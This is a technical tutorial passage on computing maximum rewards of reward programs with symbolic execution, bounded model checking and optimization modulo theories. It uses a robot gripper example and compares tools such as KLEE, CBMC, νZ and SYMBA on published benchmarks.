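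Small differences in how the code is written can also change the number of paths. In C, `if (d < 50 && h > 200)` checks the second condition only if the first is true, so it compiles to two branches and gives three paths. With `&` in place of `&&`, the program computes both conditions and branches once, giving two paths. In *Benchmarking Symbolic Execution Using Constraint Problems*, Verma and Yap (2020) translated the same puzzles into C in up to 12 ways. The choice of translation strongly affected the running times of KLEE and a tool derived from it, much more than those of the bounded model checker LLBMC.

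### Starting from an ordinary run

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on ordinary values and symbols at the same time. With d = 0.3 and h = 0, the gripper program returns 2.7, and the tool records the branch conditions d ≥ 0.05, h ≤ 0.2 and h < 0.02. The tool needs no feasibility queries for this path, because the program has just taken it.

To find another path, the tool keeps the conditions before some branch, negates the condition at that branch, and queries the solver for an input. Negating h < 0.02 gives a cube slightly above the table, for example at h = 0.1. Negating h ≤ 0.2 gives d ≥ 0.05 and h > 0.2, which is the path of the knocked cube. Repeating this covers all six paths with seven queries instead of 14. Five of the queries return a new input, and the other two are unsatisfiable.

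Concolic execution can also run code that the tool can't translate, such as a call to a physics simulator, but it may then miss paths. If the program branches on the result of `touching()`, the tool gets only true or false, with no formula to negate. The other side of the branch stays unexplored unless a later input happens to take it. A new input can also follow a different path from the predicted one, for example because an external function changed a variable and the tool didn't track the change. Baldoni and colleagues cite a study that found a rate of over 60% for such divergences. A table built this way contains rewards that the program can return, but its largest entry isn't an upper bound unless the tool has accounted for every path.

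The method suits reward programs because training produces many ordinary inputs. Suppose a training log contains a state where the cube is 25 centimetres up and the gripper is half a metre away, with a reward of 2, which looks harmless. Following that state's path symbolically and maximizing the result formula gives 9.95. Noller and colleagues do the same with inputs from a fuzzer, a program that changes inputs at random and keeps the useful ones. Whenever their tool imports an input, it tries to maximize the cost along that input's path and sends any improved input back to the fuzzer.

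### Dropping paths that cannot win

If only the overall maximum matters, the tool can abandon a path before reaching its end. It adds an upper bound on the path's reward so far to an upper bound on what the remaining code can add. If the sum is no higher than the best reward already found, the tool can safely drop the path.

Suppose the tool has already finished the grasped-and-lifted path and found a maximum of 12. In the copy with a grasp but no lift, r is at most 2 and the resting bonus can add 3, so the total can't exceed 5 and the tool drops this copy. It also drops the copy with neither a grasp nor a lift, which can reach at most 2.95. This removes four of the six paths. The copy with a lift but no grasp has a bound of 9.95 + 3 = 12.95, which is above 12, so the tool has to continue to the last `if`, where it finds that the resting bonus is impossible.

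A sharper bound would use the fact that the lifting term and the resting bonus exclude each other and together add at most 10. The tool could then drop every ungrasped path right after the first `if`, because −0.05 + 10 is less than 12. The search would still correctly return 12, but it would never report the knocked cube. To check the rule about grasping, the tool should compare ungrasped copies with the rule's limit of 5 rather than with the best reward found.

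The bound must also hold for everything the remaining code might do. If a later line multiplies r by 3, adding up the remaining bonuses is not enough. Many tools instead use heuristics to prune paths. Bailey and Nicholas list removing "low-value" paths among the standard ways to keep the number of paths manageable. But a path that looks unpromising halfway may still end with the highest reward, so the largest value found after such pruning is not a proved maximum.

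Safe pruning works best if the search finds a high reward early. If the tool had started with the path whose maximum is −0.05, it could not have dropped anything at that point.

### Searching for the costliest path

Research on slow programs has produced several ways to reach extreme paths early. *WISE* (Burnim, Juvekar and Sen, 2009) measures the length of a path by the number of conditional statements on it. It explores every path for small inputs and finds which branches the longest paths take. From these it derives a policy that labels each side of each conditional as forbidden, allowed only when the other side is impossible, or always allowed. For larger inputs, it explores only the branches the policy permits.

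For inserting numbers into a sorted list, the policy is to move to the next element whenever possible, which makes the numbers arrive in increasing order. With ten numbers, the policy reduces the 3,628,800 paths of an exhaustive search to one. Mergesort is harder because its slowest runs take elements alternately from two lists, and a fixed label can't represent alternation. With 15 numbers, the policy still leaves 2,216,426 paths.

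Burnim and colleagues prove that the policy keeps a worst-case path for every input size if the exhaustive stage covers large enough inputs, but the tool can't detect when this condition is met. They determined by hand that inputs of size eight or less were enough for their nine benchmarks. A program that switches to a different algorithm above 40 elements would need exhaustive search up to at least 41. Similarly, a reward program that scores crowded scenes by a separate rule would need exhaustive search up to scenes crowded enough to trigger that rule.

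*Symbolic Complexity Analysis using Context-preserving Histories*, by Luckow, Kersten and Păsăreanu, presents SPF-WCA, a tool that lets the choice at a branch depend on earlier branches. The tool can therefore learn to alternate between choices, but it still learns from small inputs.

*PYSE* describes a tool of the same name that uses reinforcement learning at the full input size. At each branch, an agent chooses the true or false side based on the current condition and, by default, the previous two conditions and the choices made there. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the path is still feasible. If it isn't, the reward is −20 and the run ends. A small recurrent neural network estimates the total future reward of each choice. The agent takes the choice with the higher estimate 90% of the time and chooses randomly the other 10%.

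With so few random choices, the agent would mostly repeat paths it had already explored. PYSE therefore first simulates the agent's choices on the explored part of the tree, which takes almost no time, until they lead to an unexplored branch. The next symbolic run starts by following that route. The table gives the number of paths each tool explored and the time it took, excluding the time WISE and SPF-WCA spent learning from small inputs. "Unfinished" means the tool exceeded 1,000 minutes.

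| Program and input size | WISE | SPF-WCA | PYSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion sort, 100 | 1 path, 9 s | same as WISE | 2 paths, 23 min |
| Text search (Boyer–Moore), 30 | 88,573 paths, 44 min | 19,683 paths, 10 min | 3 paths, 20 s |
| Travelling salesman, 10 | unfinished | wrong path | 102 paths, 41 min |
| Shortest routes (Dijkstra), 20 | 91,275 paths, 114 min | wrong path | 1,020 paths, 173 min |
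| Shortest routes (Dijkstra), 30 | unfinished | unfinished | 5,534 paths, 819 min |

PYSE is much slower than WISE when the pattern is simple, because it has to train its network. Even on the shortest-routes program with 20 inputs, it took longer than WISE, although it explored about a ninetieth as many paths. It does better on irregular programs at sizes the others can't handle, but nobody could confirm that the path it found there was the longest, and the method doesn't guarantee it. SPF-WCA's result for text search also depends on its training. When it learned from inputs of sizes 6 and 7 instead of 3 and 4, it found the longest path at once.

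For a reward program, the search needs a measure other than path length. Every path through the gripper program passes exactly three `if` statements, so all the paths are equally long. *PYSE* suggests replacing the reward of 1 with another quantity, such as the memory that a step uses. Here that could be the amount a branch adds to r. The lifting branch adds 10h, which varies with h, so the solver would still have to maximize the result formula at the end of each path.

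The smart-contract experiment by Noller and colleagues comes closest to this case because its cost depends on the input values as well as the path. The starting input had a cost of 3. After five hours, symbolic execution alone had reached 1,000,107, cost-guided fuzzing alone 11,934,664 on average, and the two together 16,218,905. All three figures are costs the program can incur, but an input with a higher cost may exist.

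## Path explosion and bounded model checking

The gripper program has only six paths, but a few ordinary lines can produce hundreds of thousands. Suppose a robot has 12 joints, and the reward program receives a score for each one, such as how closely the joint follows a recorded motion. To keep any single joint from dominating the reward, the program clips each score to the range from −1 to 1 and adds up the results:

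```python
def reward(x):               # x holds one score per joint
    r = 0
    for i in range(12):
        c = x[i]
        if c < -1:
            c = -1
        elif c > 1:
            c = 1
        r = r + c
    return r
```

Each score can be below the range, inside it or above it, and the outcome for one joint doesn't restrict the others, so the program has 3¹² = 531,441 paths. At each joint, symbolic execution needs four feasibility queries for every copy that reaches it, or 1,062,880 in total. At ten milliseconds each, the queries take about three hours. Symbolic execution then needs 531,441 maximizations to find that the maximum is 12, which is obvious from reading the program. KLEE's query splitting and caching would leave only 48 distinct queries, since each comparison involves one joint, but KLEE would still have to create every copy.

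Loops multiply the count further. If the program scores five time steps in the same way, it has 3⁶⁰ paths, about 4 × 10²⁸. A loop that checks whether each of 20 objects is in a bin has 2²⁰ paths, about a million. If the number of iterations depends on the input, the number of paths may be unlimited. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a loop that reads a new input on each pass and stops at the first one that isn't positive.

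### Reducing the number of paths

State merging rejoins copies after they have forked. Once the program has clipped the first score, the three copies are about to run the same statement and differ only in the value of c. The tool can replace them with one copy in which c is the if-then-else term

ite(x₁ < −1, −1, ite(x₁ > 1, 1, x₁))

The merged path condition is "below, inside or above the range", which is always true. Merging after every joint leaves a single path at the end and needs 48 queries in all. Merging is also exact because the term gives the right value in each case.

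Merging makes the formula harder to solve, because the solver has to split the cases that the tool no longer splits. The analysis also no longer produces a table with one maximum per path. Merging can even slow the analysis down if many later branches test the merged variable. Baldoni and colleagues describe a heuristic that estimates how often later conditions will use the variables in which two copies differ, and merges only if the estimate is low. Compilers sometimes do the merging. LLVM has an instruction that selects one of two values without branching, and if the compiler uses it for clipping, a tool such as KLEE gets an if-then-else term and doesn't fork.

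Function summaries let a tool avoid analyzing the same code repeatedly. If the clipping is in its own function, the tool can analyze that function once, store its three cases with their results, and insert them at all 12 calls, but the solver must still handle the same combinations of cases. Some tools summarize only the paths they have explored so far, and an upper bound that relies on such a summary may be wrong. Loops are harder to summarize. Early methods handled only loops that change a variable by a fixed amount on each pass, and Baldoni and colleagues list nested loops as an open problem.

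Chu and Jaffar (2011), in *Symbolic Simulation on Complicated Loops for WCET Path Analysis*, use summaries to bound a program's running time. For each piece of code, their tool stores the longest running time and a condition under which it may reuse that time later. Reuse can overestimate the total. In one of their examples, a program takes one time unit if a > 0, and otherwise takes two units and sets x to 0. It then takes three more units if x > 0. The tool analyzes the a > 0 side first and stores a time of three units for the second `if`. Reusing this time on the other side gives a total of five, but x is 0 there, so the second `if` adds nothing and the true maximum is four, from the a > 0 side. To avoid this error, the tool also stores the slowest path through the code and reuses its time only if that path is still possible.

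With this check, the result is exact for programs without loops. A loop with 100 passes and one branch would produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so the tool merges all paths at the end of each pass. Unlike an if-then-else term, this merge keeps only linear inequalities that hold on every path. If x is 0 on one path and 2 on another, the merged description is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, which also allows x = 1. The final bound is still safe, though it may be too high. Merging can make the analysis shorter than an ordinary run of the program. Bubble sort's running time grows with the square of the array's length, but the number of inner-loop passes the tool explores grows only linearly.

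Another remedy is to skip code that can't affect the reward. Reward functions often also write log entries or fill a dictionary with diagnostics, and each `if` in that code can double the number of paths. Program slicing traces which statements influence a chosen variable, here r, and removes the rest. The tracing has to include indirect influence. For example, a line that sets `done = True` matters if a later line subtracts 10 from r when `done` is true.

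The simplest remedy is a depth limit, which stops each copy after a fixed number of branches or loop passes. It always works, but it leaves paths unexplored.

### When some paths remain unexplored

The share of paths explored is a poor measure of how close the search is to the maximum. If a depth-first tool always tries the below-range case first in the clipping program, the highest reward among its first 1,000 paths is 0, because the first five joints are below the range on all of them. After 177,147 paths, a third of the total, the highest reward is 10, while the true maximum is 12.

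The highest reward found in a partial search is a lower bound on the maximum, and each finished path has a proved maximum for its own inputs. The first 177,147 paths cover all inputs where the first score, x₁, is below −1, so the tool has proved that the reward is at most 10 for those inputs.

An upper bound for all inputs also requires a bound on every unfinished copy, including those the tool abandoned, for example because it ran out of memory. In the clipping program, the copies with x₁ ≥ −1 can get at most 1 from the first joint and 11 from the rest, so the maximum lies between 10, the best reward found, and 12, the proved upper bound. Such a pair of numbers is called a bracket.

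### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking doesn't list the paths. It encodes every execution up to a fixed loop bound k as one formula and asks a solver for a violation. The next program gives two points for each cube that the robot has lifted:

```python
def reward(n, h):            # n cubes with heights h[0], h[1], ...
    r = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if h[i] > 0.2:
            r = r + 2
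        i = i + 1
    return r
```

Suppose its author had three cubes in mind and states that the reward never exceeds 6. With k = 3, the check works as follows:

1. **Unroll the loop.** Replace it with three copies of its body. Each copy sits inside the previous one and starts with the loop condition, so the third can run only if the first two did.
2. **Rename variables.** Each assignment to r gets a new name, as in the hand translation of the gripper program.
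3. **Join the branches.** Where two branches meet, an if-then-else term selects the right value.
4. **Assert the bound.** Ask the solver for an input that breaks it.
5. **Add an unwinding assertion.** After the last copy, assert that the loop condition is false, and ask the solver for an input that breaks this too.

The first three steps produce these equations:

r₀ = 0
r₁ = ite(0 < n and h₀ > 0.2, r₀ + 2, r₀)
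r₂ = ite(1 < n and h₁ > 0.2, r₁ + 2, r₁)
r₃ = ite(2 < n and h₂ > 0.2, r₂ + 2, r₂)

The query r₃ > 6 is unsatisfiable. If the stated range for n ends at 3, the unwinding assertion holds, and the two results together prove the bound of 6 for every allowed input. If the range extends past 3, the assertion fails. The bound is false in that case, because four lifted cubes score 8, and running the check again with k = 4 finds this violation.

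Without the unwinding assertion, the first check would have reported no violation, and a careless reader would have taken 6 as proved. Tools usually have an option to turn these assertions off. With them off, finding no violation covers only executions with at most k passes through each loop. Any violation found is still a real execution, even if k was too small for the rest of the program.

The formula grows much more slowly than the number of paths. Raising the maximum from three cubes to 20 increases the number of equations from four to 21 and the number of paths from 15 to 2,097,151.

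Some loops can be checked without a bound. Suppose a variable `best` starts at 0, and each pass replaces it with the larger of `best` and a score clipped at 1. If `best` is at most 1 before a pass, it is also at most 1 afterwards, so it never exceeds 1 however often the loop runs. This argument generalizes to k-induction, which assumes that the claim holds for k consecutive passes and proves it for the next.

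### The cost of a larger loop bound

In a Delft bachelor's thesis, Frânculescu (2026), in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, measured how the cost of a check grows with k. CBMC turns the program into a purely Boolean formula, which is a list of clauses, and passes it to a SAT solver. These are the results for two sorting programs:

| k | Bubble sort, clauses | Bubble sort, time | Merge sort, clauses | Merge sort, time |
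| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 128,351 | 0.22 s | 1,256,265 | 3.95 s |
| 20 | 638,709 | 0.84 s | 5,404,100 | 41.88 s |
| 50 | 4,543,771 | 6.47 s | 36,616,727 | 3,081.84 s |
| 100 | 19,684,749 | 32.58 s | – | timeout |

The number of clauses for merge sort grows roughly with the square of k, although the thesis describes the growth as exponential. Only the time rises faster. From k = 10 to k = 50, the bubble sort formula becomes 35 times larger and takes 29 times longer, while the merge sort formula becomes 29 times larger and takes 780 times longer. Formula size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The merge sort clause counts may be wrong, however, because the thesis gives exactly the same counts for a program that converts linked lists. One of the two sets is probably a copying mistake.

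CBMC copies a loop body k times even if the program needs fewer passes. Binary search needs about seven passes for 100 elements, but the formula CBMC generated for it still grew from 36,878 clauses at k = 5 to 593,483 at k = 100. Raising k added no work for two floating-point programs without loops. Frânculescu recommends raising k slowly. For a reward program that loops over 12 joints, the right k is known in advance, and a larger one only adds work.

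### Diamond formulas

Solving a short formula can take as much work as checking the paths separately. Henry, Asavoae and colleagues met this problem in *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2018, first published in 2014), where they computed the longest time that control programs can take. An aircraft's control loop, for example, has to finish before the next clock tick. Each block of code has a known running time, and the program's total time is the sum over the blocks that run. Maximizing this total is the same kind of problem as maximizing a reward made up of bonuses.

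To find the longest running time of a program, researchers unrolled its loops, encoded it as one formula, and used Z3 to narrow down the maximum by bisection. The last step, proving that no run takes longer than the longest one found, was extremely slow even for very small programs.

Their explanation uses a program with n fragments. Fragment i tests a Boolean variable bᵢ twice. If bᵢ is true, the first test leads to a block of cost 2 and the second to a block of cost 3. If bᵢ is false, the costs are 3 and 2. Each fragment therefore has a total cost of 5, and the program has a total cost of 5n.

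To prove this, the solver has to show that a total above 5n is impossible. The SAT solver chooses a value for every bᵢ, and the theory solver adds up the two costs xᵢ and yᵢ of every fragment i and finds that the sum does not exceed 5n. In the gripper program, the theory solver could derive a contradiction from two comparisons and rule out many cases at once. Here it needs all the choices, because if it leaves out the values for one fragment, nothing limits that fragment's cost or the total. Each recorded clause therefore rules out a single combination, and there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than four trillion for 42 fragments.

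Researchers call these diamond formulas, because in a drawing of the program each fragment splits into two routes that meet again. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) explains that no heuristic for choosing values can help a solver of the standard design. Such a solver only combines comparisons that occur in the formula, and the useful one, xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ 5, doesn't occur there.

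*A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (Hadarean, Horn and King, 2015) turned this observation into a general theorem. The theorem concerns a set of complete true-or-false assignments that each satisfy the formula's logical structure. If each assignment contains exactly one minimal arithmetic conflict, and none contains another's conflict, then every proof that the formula is unsatisfiable must record at least as many conflicts as there are assignments in the set. The diamond example has 2ⁿ such assignments.

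The theorem applies only to solvers restricted to the original comparisons. Monniaux describes a different design that assigns numbers during the search and creates new comparisons when this fails. Its work on diamonds grows only linearly with n, but an experimental solver of this kind took unacceptably long on some of the formulas from Henry and colleagues.

The difficulty affects only the proof that no higher total exists, since the solver can show that a total of 5n is possible by finding one combination that reaches it. A search on a reward program can therefore find the true maximum within seconds and then run for hours without confirming it.

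### Cuts

Henry and colleagues solved the problem by adding the missing facts to the formula as constraints called cuts. A cut already follows from the formula, so it excludes no solutions and leaves the maximum unchanged. In the example, the cut for each fragment is xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ 5. Adding the cuts together gives a total of at most 5n, whatever the values of the bᵢ.

Cuts also help when they don't settle the question by themselves. Suppose the solver is looking for a total of at least 100, and a cut limits the second half of the program to 40. If the solver's choices limit the first half to 42, it can abandon them without trying any combination in the second half.

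To find cuts automatically, Henry and colleagues looked for points where several routes through the code meet. For each one, they went back to the point where the routes had split and calculated the running time of the slowest route between the two. This calculation is quick because it ignores the branch conditions, so it may count a route that no input follows. One of their examples is a rate limiter, which keeps a value from changing by more than 10 per tick. Its first `if` lowers a value that has risen too far, and its second raises a value that has fallen too far. The cuts limit the two parts to 21 and 22 processor cycles, for a total of 43. The solver finds a maximum of 36, because no run makes both corrections. The cuts speed up the search without changing this maximum, which still depends on the path conditions.

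The table shows their results for eight programs, with execution times in cycles on an ARMv7 processor. The "longest route" figures are computed without checking whether the route is possible, and "unfinished" means the computation took more than one hour.

| Program | Longest route | Computed maximum | Cuts | Time with cuts | Time without cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cruise-control | 881 | 873 | 13 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
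| digital-stopwatch | 1,012 | 954 | 53 | 0.6 s | 2,104.2 s |
| fly-by-wire | 6,361 | 5,848 | 163 | 10.8 s | unfinished |
| tdf | 5,789 | 5,727 | 254 | 13.0 s | unfinished |
| miniflight | 17,980 | 14,752 | 251 | 40.9 s | unfinished |
| statemate | 3,297 | 3,211 | 143 | 943.5 s | unfinished |
| autopilot | 12,663 | 5,734 | 498 | 1,808.8 s | unfinished |
| nsichneu | 17,242 | 13,298 | 378 | about 6.5 h | unfinished |

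Excluding impossible routes lowers the computed maximum by only 1% for tdf, an industrial avionics program, but by 55% for autopilot, because parts of autopilot never run on the same clock tick. The computed maximum can still be higher than the true one, since the encoding uses arbitrary values in place of code it can't translate.

Henry and colleagues needed better cuts for the nsichneu program, which they had simplified to one pass of its main loop. They combined neighbouring portions in pairs, then combined those pairs, and so on. They then maximized the cost of each portion, from smallest to largest, and used each result as a tighter cut for the next. Henry's *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation and Decision Procedures* (2014) compares giving a portion its own formula with keeping the whole program's formula and maximizing only that portion's cost. The second way can give tighter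 cuts because the whole program's formula limits the portion to inputs that the rest of the program can pass to it. After one hour, the proved upper bound for nsichneu was 13,332, which is 0.3% above the exact value that took 6.5 hours to find.

The scripts that PatrickTrentin88, in *wcet_omt*, has published rerun these benchmarks with and without cuts, using Z3 or another optimizing solver, OptiMathSAT.

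Solvers can also generate cuts themselves. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI coding agent write a complete SMT solver for equalities and asked it to overcome the exponential behaviour on diamonds. The agent added a step before the search that finds the equalities that follow from both sides of an "or" and adds them to the problem. The solver then handled the diamond problems instantly. It doesn't support arithmetic, so it can't analyze a reward program, but the same idea applies to inequalities, because any upper limit that holds on both sides of an `if` is a valid cut.

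### Cuts for the clipped sum

The clipping program has the same structure as the diamonds. To contradict r > 12, a solver needs an upper limit on the clipped score cᵢ of each of the 12 joints, and the comparison that provides this limit depends on whether the unclipped score is below, inside or above the range. A solver that uses only these comparisons may have to rule out all 531,441 combinations separately.

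The cuts are cᵢ ≤ 1 for each joint. Adding them gives r ≤ 12, so the query r > 12 is immediately unsatisfiable. Some solvers may find this shortcut without help, because they split the equation cᵢ = 1 into cᵢ ≤ 1 and cᵢ ≥ 1 and can then use the first inequality in the other two cases. Writing the cuts out means the proof doesn't depend on whether the solver does this.

Each cut needs its own proof before it goes into the formula. Here the solver must show that cᵢ > 1 is unsatisfiable for each joint, which takes three cases per joint, or 36 in total. Without this check, a false cut could exclude real states. If the program clips one joint at 1.5 instead of 1, adding cᵢ ≤ 1 for that joint would appear to prove a maximum of 12, although the program can return 12.5.

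Cuts on single terms are not always enough. Suppose two joints share a power supply, which limits their scores to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The true maximum is then 11, but the 12 cuts only give an upper bound of 12, and the solver has to search the combinations to lower it to 11. Adding a cut for the pair, c₁ + c₂ ≤ 1, requires checking nine cases and lowers the bound to 11 directly.

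## From satisfiability answers to a maximum

Given the gripper program and its ranges, an ordinary SMT solver returns some input that satisfies them, and that input's reward may be 2.7, 9 or any other value the program can return. Three procedures find the maximum reward, 12. The first two send an unmodified solver a series of queries about r, and the third builds the optimization into the solver's search.

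### Demanding a better witness

The simplest procedure starts from any witness and keeps demanding a better one:

1. Ask for any input in the ranges and record its reward v.
2. Ask for an input with r > v.
3. If the answer is "satisfiable", replace v with the new witness's reward and repeat step 2. If it is "unsatisfiable", v is the maximum.

On the gripper program, the witnesses might score 2.7, 9, 11.49 and then 12, after which r > 12 is unsatisfiable. But the solver could instead follow 11.49 with 11.9, 11.99, 11.999 and so on forever, and each answer would be correct. Tsiskaridze, Barrett and Tinelli (2024), in *Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories*, call this a Zeno-style chain and prove that the procedure finishes if no infinite chain of improvements exists. Rewards in whole thousandths of a point meet that condition, since there are only 17,001 of them from −2 to 15, but real-number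 rewards do not.

The usual remedy is to require a minimum improvement, such as r ≥ v + 0.01. The search on the gripper program then takes at most about 1,700 queries, and the final "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the maximum is below v + 0.01.

### Bisection

Bisection starts from a bracket, which for the gripper program can be −2 to 15, because the program returns −2 at d = 2 and h = 0.1, and 15 is the sum of the terms' maximum values. The first query tests whether r > 6.5, the midpoint, is satisfiable. If it is, the lower end rises to at least 6.5, and if not, the upper end falls to 6.5. Each query at least halves the bracket, so after n queries its width is at most 17/2ⁿ. Eleven queries are enough for a width of 0.01, since 17/2¹¹ is about 0.0083.

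The search is often shorter, because a witness usually scores more than the midpoint. If the first witness scores 9, the next midpoint is 12, and r > 12 is unsatisfiable. If the third query, r > 10.5, then returns the witness that scores 11.49, the search needs at most six more queries, or nine in total.

The result is a bracket, not an exact value. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that narrowing the bracket until its two ends meet may take forever over the real numbers. It is quicker to guess a round number inside the bracket and check it with two queries, here r = 12 and r > 12.

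If no upper limit is known, one can try r > 1, r > 2, r > 4 and so on until a query is unsatisfiable. For the gripper program, the first unsatisfiable query is r > 16. If the reward has no upper limit, none of the queries is unsatisfiable and the search doesn't end.

### The cost of the last query

The final "unsatisfiable" usually takes longer than all the other answers, because the solver can stop at the first solution if there is one but has to rule out every case to prove there is none. *OptCE*, in which Albuquerque, Araújo and colleagues minimized functions by running a model checker repeatedly, reports that runs that found a better point were generally faster than runs that proved there was none.

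Refutations also get harder as the threshold approaches the maximum. Suppose the diamond formula has 42 fragments, each with a total cost of 5, and the solver is also given the fact that no single block costs more than 3. The total is then at most 42 × 6 = 252 before the solver decides anything, and each fragment it decides lowers this limit by 1. To refute a total above 230, it only has to decide 22 fragments, so each recorded clause rules out about a million combinations of the other 20, and the refutation takes about four million clauses. To refute a total above 210, the true maximum, it has to decide all 42, so each clause rules out only one combination, and the refutation takes more than four trillion clauses.

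This favours the first procedure, which needs only one refutation. Bisection may need several, some of them close to the maximum. Bjørner and Phan tried a refined bisection in Z3 that used each refutation to lower the upper end below the midpoint when possible. The refined version performed worse than demanding improvements, because Z3 spent much of its time refuting bounds.

However, bisection has an advantage if time may run out. Each unsatisfiable answer proves an upper bound on the reward, so an interrupted search leaves an interval that contains the maximum, whereas the first procedure leaves only the best reward found so far.

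### Optimizing inside the solver

Both procedures treat the solver as a black box, so they can't control which witness it returns. Optimization modulo theories (OMT) changes the solver so that it searches for the best witness. For linear arithmetic, it uses the simplex method, a standard way to maximize a linear formula under linear inequalities. The inequalities define a region with flat sides. If this region has corners and a maximum exists, the maximum is reached at a corner, and simplex moves from corner to corner without lowering the value.

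Bjørner and Phan describe the loop in νZ, the optimizing part of Z3. On the gripper program it could run like this:

1. The solver finds a consistent set of branch outcomes, say "lifted, not grasped".
2. Simplex maximizes r under those conditions, which gives 9.95.
3. The solver adds the constraint r > 9.95 and continues its search. Only "grasped and lifted" can satisfy it, and simplex gives 12 there.
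4. The solver adds r > 12 and finds that no branch outcomes remain.

This takes two maximizations, while the table with one maximum per path took six. If the solver started with the worst path and improved one path at a time, it would also need six. It can't make tiny improvements forever, because it maximizes at most once for each set of branch outcomes, and there are finitely many sets. It still has to do the final refutation, so OMT solvers also do poorly on diamond formulas unless someone adds cuts.

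Integers complicate the second step because the best corner may have fractional coordinates. νZ uses simplex to improve integer objectives only while the improvements are whole numbers. *Pushing the envelope of Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear-Arithmetic Cost Functions* (Sebastiani and Trentin, 2014) adds integer programming techniques to extend Sebastiani and Tomasi's earlier method to costs that mix integers and rationals.

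According to Tsiskaridze and colleagues, building optimization into the solver can be more efficient than calling it repeatedly, but this requires invasive changes to the solver and may not be possible for every theory.

### SYMBA's black-box method

SYMBA, the tool by Li and colleagues, avoids those changes by sending ordinary queries to an unmodified solver. It chooses the queries so that the witnesses move to the edges of the allowed region. It needs non-strict inequalities, so the gripper program's d < 0.05 and h > 0.2 would become d ≤ 0.05 and h ≥ 0.2.

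Suppose the first witness is d = 1 and h = 0.5, which scores 4. SYMBA searches for a better input that lies on at least one more boundary, such as d = 0.05 and h = 0.9, which scores 8.95. From there it can reach the corner at d = 0.05 and h = 1, which scores 9.95. No further step of this kind improves the reward, so SYMBA queries the solver for any input that scores above 9.95. The solver has to return one with a grasp, and the same steps then raise the score to 12. A query for a score above 12 is unsatisfiable, so 12 is the maximum.

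The same queries detect objectives without a maximum. In one example from the paper, y lies between 1 and 3, x is either between 1 and 3 or at least 4, and the objective is x + y. From the point x = 5, y = 3, SYMBA can increase x along the boundary y = 3. It then queries the solver for a point where this boundary meets another and x + y is at least as high. No such point exists, so x + y has no upper bound.

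SYMBA can optimize several objectives together and reuse the witnesses, for example to find the range of every intermediate variable in a reward program. It also keeps the upper bounds it has proved. In the example, if it is stopped after finishing with y as a separate objective but before finding a bound for x + y, it can still report y ≤ 3.

### Objectives that νZ and OptiMathSAT accept

νZ accepts linear integer and real terms as objectives, and also bit-vectors, the fixed-width sequences of bits that C programs use for integers. For a four-bit number, Bjørner and Phan give the bits weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. These are the weights of an unsigned number. In a signed number, the first bit counts −8, so the bits 1111 mean −1, but νZ ranks them highest. A reward stored as a signed C integer therefore needs an adjustment before maximization, such as flipping the first bit.

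For several objectives, Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein (2015), in *νZ - An Optimizing SMT Solver*, offer three combinations:

- **Lexicographic**, the default, optimizes the first objective and uses the next to break ties. In the clipping program with 12 joints, every state with all scores at or above 1 has the maximum reward. Minimizing the sum of the scores as a second objective selects the state where they all equal 1.
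- **Pareto** returns the solutions in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Maximizing both r and d in the gripper program, with distances in whole millimetres, gives 2,001 solutions, all with the cube at one metre. In the last one, the gripper is two metres away and still scores 8.
- **Box** optimizes each objective separately. One call can return both the minimum and the maximum of the gripper's reward, −2 and 12.

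νZ also accepts soft constraints, which are conditions with weights that the solver should satisfy if it can. A reward made up of fixed bonuses is exactly this kind of problem. Suppose a program gives one point each for grasping, lifting and resting. One of νZ's algorithms, MaxRes, starts from the upper limit of 3 and finds that lifting and resting conflict. It lowers the limit to 2 and replaces the two conditions with "lifted or resting". Grasping is compatible with this, so the maximum is 2. MaxRes thus ends with a satisfiable query, and its refutations come earlier, each about a set of conflicting bonuses. On many larger problems it is much faster than νZ's other main algorithm, which improves the best solution step by step.

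In the evaluation by Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, νZ solved all 2,435 of SYMBA's benchmarks in 0.2 to 36 seconds each. Longest-path problems, which resemble adding up bonuses, took up to 36 seconds with about 3,000 clauses but timed out with about 30,000.

OptiMathSAT, an extension of the solver MathSAT, accepts linear objectives over Booleans, integers and rationals. It also accepts soft constraints and can minimize the largest of several terms (MinMax). Other work extends OMT to nonlinear and floating-point arithmetic.

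Z3 has returned a wrong optimum at least once, so it is worth checking any optimizer's reported maximum M with a separate query for r > M.

### Rewards without a highest or lowest value

Without the constraint 0 ≤ d, the gripper's reward has no upper limit, so a procedure that only searches for better witnesses would run forever. νZ avoids this by calculating with two extra symbols: ∞, which is larger than every ordinary number, and ε, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Before optimizing, it can check whether r ≥ ∞ is satisfiable. In this example it is, so νZ reports that the reward is unbounded.

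A reward can also approach a value without reaching it. On the path "lifted, not grasped", the reward is 10h − d with h > 0.2 and d ≤ 2. It falls towards 0 as h approaches 0.2 with the gripper two metres away, but no input scores exactly 0. νZ represents this unattained limit as 10ε, the reward at h = 0.2 + ε.

Replacing h > 0.2 with h ≥ 0.2, as SYMBA requires, gives the same limit but a misleading witness. At h = 0.2 and d = 2, the original program doesn't count the cube as lifted and returns −2.

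Maxima can have this problem too. With the limited reach (d ≥ h − 0.8), the upper bound of 10.45 is correct, but no state scores exactly 10.45.

An optimizer should report these cases separately. Z3 and OptiMathSAT use similar commands, but the SMT-LIB standard has none for optimization. At a 2025 workshop, Tsiskaridze, Reynolds and colleagues, in *A Proposal for an OMT Extension to SMT-LIB*, proposed the following answers:

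| Answer | Meaning | Gripper program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| optimal | No input beats the one found | Maximize r: 12 |
| limit-optimal | No best input exists, but the possible improvement is limited | Minimize r for "lifted, not grasped": approaches 0 |
| unbounded | Inputs can improve without limit | Maximize r without 0 ≤ d |
| non-optimal | The solver found an input but could not establish any of the above | Time ran out at 11.49 |
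| unsat | The constraints allow no input | h > 0.2 and h < 0.1 |
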